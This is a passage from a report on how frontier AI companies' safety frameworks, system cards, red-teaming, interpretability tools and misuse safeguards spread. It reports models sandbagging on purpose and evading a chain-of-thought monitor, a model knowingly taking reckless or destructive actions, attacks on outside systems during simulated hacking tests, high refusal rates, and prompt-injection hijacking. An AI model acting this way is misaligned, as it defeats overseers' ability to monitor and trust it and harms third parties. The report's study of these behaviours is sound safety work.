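| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | by March 2025 | 9 | 18% |
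| Amazon | by March 2025 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | by March 2025 | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | by March 2025 | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | by March 2025 | 4 | 8% |

The median score is 18 per cent. The six frameworks with all nine elements score from 18 to 34 per cent, so frameworks with the same elements can differ greatly in detail. For example, all twelve frameworks have some form of accountability, but their median score for governance is only 20 per cent, and Cohere's is 7 per cent.

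These scores are low partly because the standard is so demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that airlines and nuclear operators built up over decades. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative than looking at how far each falls short of 100 per cent. One reservation about that comparison is that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

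Some late adopters copied at least as much as earlier ones. Meta's framework scores a point higher than Google DeepMind's, although Meta published almost nine months later. It also has the highest score for risk modelling, because it sets out specific scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Other raters put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, but they also counted safety research and model cards. Meta's framework is narrow in one respect, since Meta commits to halting development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company can't reduce the risk.

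#### Practices that exist and practices that don't

To see how much companies could gain by copying each other, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any framework achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the original weights. A company that adopted all the top-scoring provisions would score 54 per cent, which they call the peer ceiling. This is three times the median and 20 percentage points above the score of Anthropic, the highest-scoring company.

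Companies outside the leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 has a formal committee of senior managers for AI risk, Microsoft names the executives responsible for particular risks, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Companies with less capable models may find such promises easier to make, though, because they are less likely to have to act on them soon.

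The gap between the median and the ceiling varies widely across the four dimensions. The table's last column shows the number of points that no combination of current frameworks could earn.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points | Points beyond the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
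| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that most AI companies may have yet to adopt good governance practices that already exist. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could borrow these without any scientific advance. Anthropic's framework describes an executive responsible for overseeing the policy and approving relevant decisions to train or release models. Eight of the other eleven companies score zero or close to it for such a role, and the other three have only a partial equivalent. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI and Meta, score zero for internal audits.

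Risk analysis may instead have an innovation problem, because companies can't copy methods that nobody has developed. No framework scores 25 per cent or more for defining an acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system, which belong to risk treatment, have a median score of 6 per cent. Google DeepMind's framework says that the company is "actively researching approaches" to this danger, which may be an honest description of the state of the science.

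The distinction is useful, but the boundary is not sharp. Even in risk analysis, the ceiling is more than twice the median, so companies have left some existing practices unused there as well. A practice can also be missing from every framework even though someone has developed it. No company scores above 10 per cent for a process to discover kinds of risk that are not yet on its list, but OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated effort to find "unknown unknowns", and published research describes methods for such searches. The peer ceiling covers only the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, so it is the same whether a practice was abandoned or never invented.

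Some gaps in governance may also have causes other than neglect. A company may have a risk committee and not mention it, or may avoid written promises that could expose it to legal claims. But a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, and they can't do that if its promises are unpublished.

All of these scores are based on what developers wrote, not on what they did. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process works, so a threshold can score well and still be too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The scores also don't cover the version of Anthropic's policy introduced in February 2026.

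Companies can also fall short of their written promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

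## How system cards and red-teaming spread

Grok 4 launched without a model card, a type of document that is older than any safety framework. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a January 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each trained model. A card would describe the model, its intended uses and its limits, and give test results separately for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, whose error rates varied with the age and gender of the person pictured. The paper focused mainly on fairness, not on weapons or hacking.

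OpenAI adopted the idea within a year, publishing a model card for its language model GPT-2, and wrote another for GPT-3 in 2020. In April 2022 it published a system card for DALL·E 2, an image generator. The system card also covered the model's filters and access rules, and outside experts' attempts to misuse it. GPT-4's system card, published with the model on 14 March 2023, was much more extensive. More than 50 outside experts had probed GPT-4, and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own.

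Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023, about 120 days after GPT-4's system card. Google included one in its Gemini 1.0 report that December, nearly nine months after GPT-4's. Safety frameworks spread at a similar pace, reaching the first rival in 90 days and the second in 241. It is harder to tell who copied whom with cards, because Google's own researchers had helped invent the format and Google had already published cards for earlier models. OpenAI mainly added attention to dangerous abilities. xAI was reporting safety tests in cards by September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4.

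The cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 had 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It was Anthropic's first card with a detailed assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the June 2026 card for those models at 319 pages.

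### What the flagship cards contain

The table compares cards for leading models from five developers. The Future of Life Institute gathered the list of OpenAI's testers and most of the evidence for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI before its cut-off of 3 June 2026. Apart from the list of testers, the rows for Anthropic and OpenAI describe cards from September. "At least" marks a length inferred from page references.

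| Developer and model | Card date | Length | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | over 200 pages | May help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons | METR (for version 5.2) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | online document | "Critical" for hacking | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, UK and US government institutes (for GPT-5.5) |
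| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | at least 8 pages, plus a separate risk report | Below every critical level, but past the early-warning mark for hacking | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | by June 2026 | at least 70 pages | High biological and chemical risk before safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
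| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | at least 4 pages | Similar to other frontier models, with no risk level assigned | none |

Most of these cards seem to have come out when their models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's card was last updated on 19 February, the day the model came out, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, the day that model launched. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of its card. OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* to share details of its tests in a system card at launch.

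Developers report unwelcome results in these documents. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the weapons-related ability listed in the table.

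The remaining four companies in the AI Safety Index publish very little of this kind. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as an achievement, while Anthropic uses the same test to assess risk. The five of nine companies that publish dangerous-capability results are the same five that have a safety framework.

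A system card's length is a poor guide to its depth, partly because developers divide the material differently. Google DeepMind puts much of its evidence in a second document, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which explains how it assessed that model against each critical level. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that such choices affect what a reader can check. A long card can also omit information that an earlier one included. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, a choice that appeared to be specific to Anthropic.

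### Missing and late cards

In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a card. Google did so first, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that the company had promised to produce such reports, both to the White House in 2023 and under a code of conduct for the G7 countries. Google replied that a card was coming.

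Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it meagre, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after making the family generally available. That report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the first release. Members of the UK parliament still accused Google of a breach of trust in August, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google answered that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AISI.

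The dispute was largely about what counts as a release. Google tied its full report to general availability and classed the spring version as a preview. The critics had the better argument, because a preview can do much the same harm as a finished product if enough people can use it. Google's rule would also let a developer delay its report by continuing to call a model a preview.

OpenAI had a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. A spokesperson quoted in *Lacking AI safety net, some powerful models come with trust issues* said it was "not a frontier model". The description was defensible, since OpenAI released more capable models with safety documents the same week. But GPT-4.1 was widely used and outperformed some rivals at programming. In May, OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results and included GPT-4.1.

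xAI gave no such explanation for Grok 4 in July. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported, the company said that it had tested the model internally but published no results. It had published a card by 19 September, 72 days after the launch, because xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) of that date reuses a refusal test from it. xAI has kept up the practice since. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

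All three companies resumed the practice within months, so it persisted better than the headlines of 2025 suggested. By 2026, California law also required large developers to publish safety summaries by the time they deployed a model.

Delays continued in 2026 but were less obvious. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, and its score on a test of abstract puzzles was 84.6 per cent, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group The Midas Project, that a Google spokesperson said Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests.

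A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, so people used it for seven days without a card. The timing and the large jump in score make this plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. A seven-day delay would also be much shorter than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint, relayed by the aggregator gentic.news, that it gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview before announcing the model on 7 April 2026, and so published its discussion of the model's risks weeks late. Whether that breached Anthropic's policy depends on whether limited access counts as public deployment.

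Publishing a card on time also doesn't mean that the developer has met its own standards. Gallagher notes that OpenAI conceded in its February 2026 safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's requirements. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous. Outsiders could at least debate this because OpenAI had published the concession, on page 29 of the report.

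### How open the wider industry is

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much companies disclose, and covers more than the safety material in system cards. It scores them on 100 indicators, each worth a point, including ones on training data, the model, risks, and how people use the product. The researchers ask companies to submit a report and then score it. But in December 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

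The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year but still 4 points above the first edition's mean in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by members of the same team, treats the fall as a real decline in transparency. It reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

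However, the size of the fall is misleading. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several stricter, so a company that disclosed as much as before could lose points. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the mean is about 49 and the fall is roughly half as large.

The drop in participation is better evidence of a decline. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74 per cent agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Stricter scoring may have discouraged some companies from taking part, but it cannot lower this figure directly. However, IBM and the business AI company Writer raised their scores considerably.

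The results also show that system cards have moved far from the 2019 proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted every card to begin with basic facts about the model, such as its type. Google, OpenAI and xAI all publish system or model cards with safety results, but they scored zero on the index's indicators for such facts, which include the model's size and architecture. Rivals might learn something about how to build a model from its architecture, but little from its refusal rate.

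#### Agents without cards

Most AI agents have no system card of their own. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking travel or writing and running code. The AI Agent Index, led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, examined thirty prominent agents using information available up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

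The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the developers of 23 gave no data from outside testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, all of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Many developers, Staufer says, "tick the AI safety box" with documents about the underlying model. A model's card can cover a good deal, since most agents outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. But an agent that can spend money or read private files has risks that a test of the model alone may miss. For instance, instructions hidden on a web page can hijack a browser agent. Browser agents had the most missing information of any type in the index, with 64 per cent of safety-related entries blank.

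Companies have copied each other's agents much faster than they have adopted system cards for them. Three leading developers launched research agents within 125 days of each other, but at the end of 2025 few agents on the market had their own system card.

### Who does the red-teaming

Much of the safety evidence in a system card comes from red-teaming and related tests of what a model can do. Developers use these terms for several types of testing. The table shows how many of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had each type for their flagship models in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

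| Form of testing | Companies | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Published internal tests for dangerous capabilities | 5 of 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Private outside testers before release | 3 of 9 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Named government institutes before release | 2 of 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Any bug bounty | 5 of 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
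| Human uplift trial on the current flagship | 0 of 9 | – |
| Testing by a rival developer | 0 of 9 | – |

#### Internal tests

Internal testing has spread furthest, but the tests vary widely. To study biological and chemical risk in Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It also gave the model long virology tasks and tested whether it could slip dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. OpenAI used expert question sets and protein-design tasks, and compared some scores with those of people with doctorates. xAI mostly used existing sets of text questions. All three cards include results for biological risk, but a model could do badly on xAI's questions and still be a useful assistant over a long project, or do well on them and be little help over a long project.

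Developers also differ in what they test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta tested whether their models could speed up AI research, while xAI published nothing on this. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic was running no tests for chemical risk, so the chemists who examined Opus 4.7 were a fairly recent addition.

Even similar tests can produce figures that are hard to compare. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of one public set of these exercises on a single attempt. OpenAI counted an exercise in its own set as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of 12 attempts. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt would score 20 per cent by the first method and 93 per cent by the second, if the attempts are independent.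 OpenAI's method suits a developer worried about persistent attackers.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have all adopted the demanding technique of testing versions of a model with its refusal training removed or reduced, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also ran their last round of tests on the version they released. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests, although it described the changes.

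#### Outside testers and government institutes

A few specialist organisations do much of the outside testing. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming in models, tested the flagship models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Irregular tested hacking ability for OpenAI and Meta, and SecureBio assessed biological risks for both. When these testers improve a method, they can use it on the next model they examine, whoever made it. Rival companies may therefore have similar tests more because they share a contractor than because they copy each other.

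The terms of access matter as much as who does the testing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI let testers use versions of its models without safety training and offered to pay all of them regardless of the results. METR and the government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI. However, testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-launch results, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards.

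Google DeepMind also decides what its cards report. Mowshowitz complained that the company did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3, which made their work impossible to check. The Future of Life Institute's comparison names three outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's list includes the data company Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025, so Scale AI was hardly an independent tester. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing.

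Government institutes have no product to sell and can bring knowledge that companies lack, particularly about weapons. The UK's AISI tested Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and signs of misalignment, with access to the model's full written reasoning. It also tested GPT-5.5, as did its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models. In April 2025 Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether it had also given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it confirmed AISI's involvement that August. The table's count of two companies may be too low, because government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their findings private.

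None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its tests, in which outsiders check the data and whether it supports the conclusions. Such a review differs from asking Apollo Research to run additional tests, although a company could call either one external evaluation.

#### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Software companies have used them for decades. Five of the nine AI developers now have one, but their offers are very different.

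Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. From 23 April to 22 June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's test questions about biological risks. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's top rate, before any bonus for a good report, is $20,000 for "rogue actions" by its main products. xAI pays for conventional security flaws such as leaked data, but explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models.

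Meta's programme is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute says in its summary that the programme covers catastrophic risks, but its detailed entry lists only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. If the detailed entry is right, only three of the five bounties reward people for finding dangerous behaviour.

#### Human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model adds to what people can already do. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another only ordinary resources, such as the internet, then compare how well they do a task related to, for example, making a biological weapon. This measures the danger described in the safety frameworks much more directly than a question set does, because it shows whether people can use the model's answers.

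Anthropic has used such trials most consistently. For Opus 4.6, it ran one to test whether the model could act as a creative biologist, and another in which people with doctorates tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. It ran none for the next version, Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised trial in OpenAI's cards since the one for GPT-5.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models in a trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran with novices in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention a new trial.

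Uplift trials spread to only a few developers, and those developers did not repeat them for every model. The pace of releases is probably one reason. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within about five months, and the results of a laboratory trial that takes several weeks to set up and run would be out of date almost as soon as it ended. An automated test can be repeated for each version with little extra effort.

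Sharing the cost, as the Forum did, lets more companies afford trials. But a trial of one model is weaker evidence about the next, particularly if the newer model is much better at planning laboratory work.

#### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company switched off some of its own models' outer safeguards to allow the testing, and both published their findings on 27 August.

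Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI had declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1 four months earlier, so the exercise produced the kind of information that a card should have contained.

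OpenAI tested how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions and jailbreaks, and whether they invented facts or schemed. The Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. In a test for invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which reduced errors but made them less useful than OpenAI's models.

A rival has expertise that few independent testers can match, and good reason to look hard for faults. It may also want to exaggerate them, but this is less of a worry when both companies publish at the same time and each can expect the same treatment from the other. However, the exercise's findings could not delay a launch because the models were already on sale. Direct comparisons of scores were also unreliable because each company knew its own models better than the other's.

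The two companies called the exercise a pilot. Ten months later, the Future of Life Institute compiled a list of testers for the nine companies' flagship models. The list included consultancies, start-ups, nonprofits and two governments, but no rival developer.

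## How interpretability tools and technical safeguards spread

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they could observe only how the models behaved. Interpretability researchers also need access to a model's internal computations, which companies with closed models don't usually give to rivals. A developer can read about a competitor's interpretability method the day it is published, but has to rebuild the method to use it on its own models.

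### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model works out what to write next, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means much, because the model spreads each idea across many numbers and reuses each number for many ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to translate these lists into something easier to read. It approximates a list x as a sum:

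x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f is a number for how strongly that feature is present. The training penalises errors in reproducing x and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero. In the versions that Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends for most people, 30 to 60 of about 262,000 features are active at a time. Many features match ideas a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

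Anthropic showed in October 2023 that the method worked on a very small language model. In May 2024 it applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. DeepScience reports that some of these features related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's 6 June announcement, OpenAI had extracted 16 million patterns from GPT-4 and released its code with the paper.

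Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out on 21 May and OpenAI's followed 16 days later, a shorter first-follower lag than for any of the five product features. But OpenAI is unlikely to have trained an autoencoder of that size and written up the results in 16 days. Both companies were probably scaling up their small experiments from 2023, and if the lag is measured from those experiments, it is about eight months.

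Google DeepMind did the most to give outsiders usable tools. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for every layer of two open-weight Gemma 2 models and for some layers of a third. Few researchers outside the industry could have afforded to train such a set. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a second set, demonstrated in Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. By then it had made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, although it hoped the tools would still be useful to others.

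Neither set of autoencoders can be used to interpret Gemini, Claude or GPT, because each autoencoder is trained on the activations of one particular model. Google DeepMind even adapted its autoencoders separately for the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models.

### Circuit tracing

A feature can show that a model is representing an idea, but not what the model does with it. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the links between features. For example, if a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a researcher might find that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then helps to activate one for Austin. The tool draws these links in a diagram called an attribution graph.

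To calculate the links, researchers replace some of the model's components with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders and use features to predict a component's output. The predictions are imperfect, so the graph explains only part of what the model did. Researchers can check a link by changing a feature's strength and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, suppressing the Texas feature should stop the model from answering "Austin".

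Anthropic published the method on 27 March 2025 in two papers, one explaining the technique and the other applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlighted the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

Sixty-three days later, Anthropic released a free version of the tool, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It works on open-weight models, so the first demonstrations used Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 instead of Claude. The Gemma graphs also built on a rival's work, because they relied on transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope.

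Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, included transcoders for every layer and advice on using them for attribution graphs. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they built it in response to a "surge of recent work" on circuits and "model biology". One of Anthropic's March papers was titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The shared word "biology" is good evidence that Google DeepMind was responding at least partly to Anthropic, about nine months after the March papers came out.

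### Interpretability in release decisions

Far fewer developers seem to have used these methods to judge whether their own models were safe to release. Anthropic is the clearest example. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, lists features that Anthropic labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". hugobowne's *Section 4b* reports that Anthropic also used features to search samples of the model's training transcripts for deception and for reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task.

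In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A behavioural test could not easily have shown whether the model knew this or had made an honest mistake. Anthropic released the models anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much the finding affected that decision.

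OpenAI argues for the safety of its models differently. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its alignment case on behavioural tests, simulated use and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. It lists activation monitoring only as something OpenAI is investigating. More than two years after OpenAI published its autoencoder for GPT-4, interpretability was still not a main part of its published case.

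The test results in the same card give OpenAI a strong reason to change this. In one test, researchers told models how to write their reasoning, for instance in alternating capitals. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied 16.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI also told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

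Some experts doubt that interpretability deserves a larger role. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that "detection is not prevention", and the institute urged Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability. The objection is a fair warning against relying on interpretability alone, but it is a weaker reason for OpenAI to hold back on interpretability, since OpenAI already relies on detection and its main way of detecting problems is getting worse.

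### Testing tools that anyone can run

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is much easier to adopt because it needs no access to a model's internals. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI assistant discovering fraud at the company using it. An "auditor" model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the software tools. A "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and other behaviour. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea this way with minutes of hands-on work.

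Petri's first release included 111 scenarios and results for 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A company whose model wins its own test invites suspicion, even if it did nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used a GPT model as one of two auditors, and one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In that version, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well.

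On 7 May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri, its alignment audit, to a nonprofit that develops AI tests, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol and said the move would help others see Petri's results as neutral. According to hugobowne, Anthropic still keeps part of a similar in-house audit private.

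The most important outside user is the UK's AISI. It built tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri before the tool was public, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage safety research. Petri is in turn based on Inspect, AISI's own open framework for testing models, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists Petri as an add-on. The current version is a joint project of the nonprofit and AISI's red team, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

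Petri has reached one of Anthropic's main competitors through AISI. AISI used an internal version of it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results in September 2026, about eleven months after Petri's launch. AISI gave Astra difficult, fully simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the setting was fake, so AISI could not say how it would act in a real one.

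When Anthropic launched Petri, the outside users it named were AISI and researchers in two training programmes, none of them a rival developer. OpenAI wrote its own new alignment tests for Astra. The first rival developer adopted the Model Context Protocol after about four months, but the protocol's users gain from sharing one standard, while a company loses little by writing its own safety tests.

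Commercial testers can have the same effect as AISI. Gray Swan, which sells automated red-teaming, measured how easily hidden instructions could hijack Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. Its attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios within 15 attempts, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Protections against biological misuse

Unlike tests, safeguards on deployed models are part of the product every customer uses. In 2025 the three leading developers strengthened their protections against biological misuse within 71 days of one another.

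Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed 56 days later, on 17 July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having "high" biological capability under its framework. This lag was close to OpenAI's 53-day lag in launching a research agent. On 1 August, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra protections, after its tests suggested that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for weapons-related knowledge. Such protections generally include training a model to refuse, screening conversations with classifiers and acting against accounts that break the rules.

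Similar models reaching similar thresholds explain the short lags better than imitation does. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards after their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI had set its "high" threshold in 2023. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, it warned in its system card for deep research that its models were close to crossing that threshold. OpenAI and Google also introduced the protections with new models, as one would expect from their frameworks, rather than just adding them to old ones in response to Anthropic.

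Anthropic may still have influenced how cautious its rivals were. It activated the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without proof that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI and Google then also acted on inconclusive evidence. After Anthropic had done this publicly, a competitor with similar test results would have found it harder to justify waiting for proof. But neither company has publicly confirmed that this affected its decisions.

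Meta described layered safeguards for Muse Spark in a report dated 28 April 2026, 341 days after Anthropic's move (Meta, 2026). The model had reached Meta's threshold for high biological and chemical risk. Meta did the same for the next version in July (Meta, 2026). The delay is also consistent with the idea that developers add safeguards when their models reach a risk threshold, because Meta had lacked a model close to the frontier for much of the time in between.

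The protections have remained in place so far. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. In July 2026 OpenAI applied its "high" rating to all three models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including the two cheaper ones. These labels show that the companies kept their safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work equally well.

### Restricting models that can hack

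In 2026, developers began to limit who could use their best models for hacking. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as much as defenders. If defenders get the model first, they have time to fix the flaws before attackers can use it to find them.

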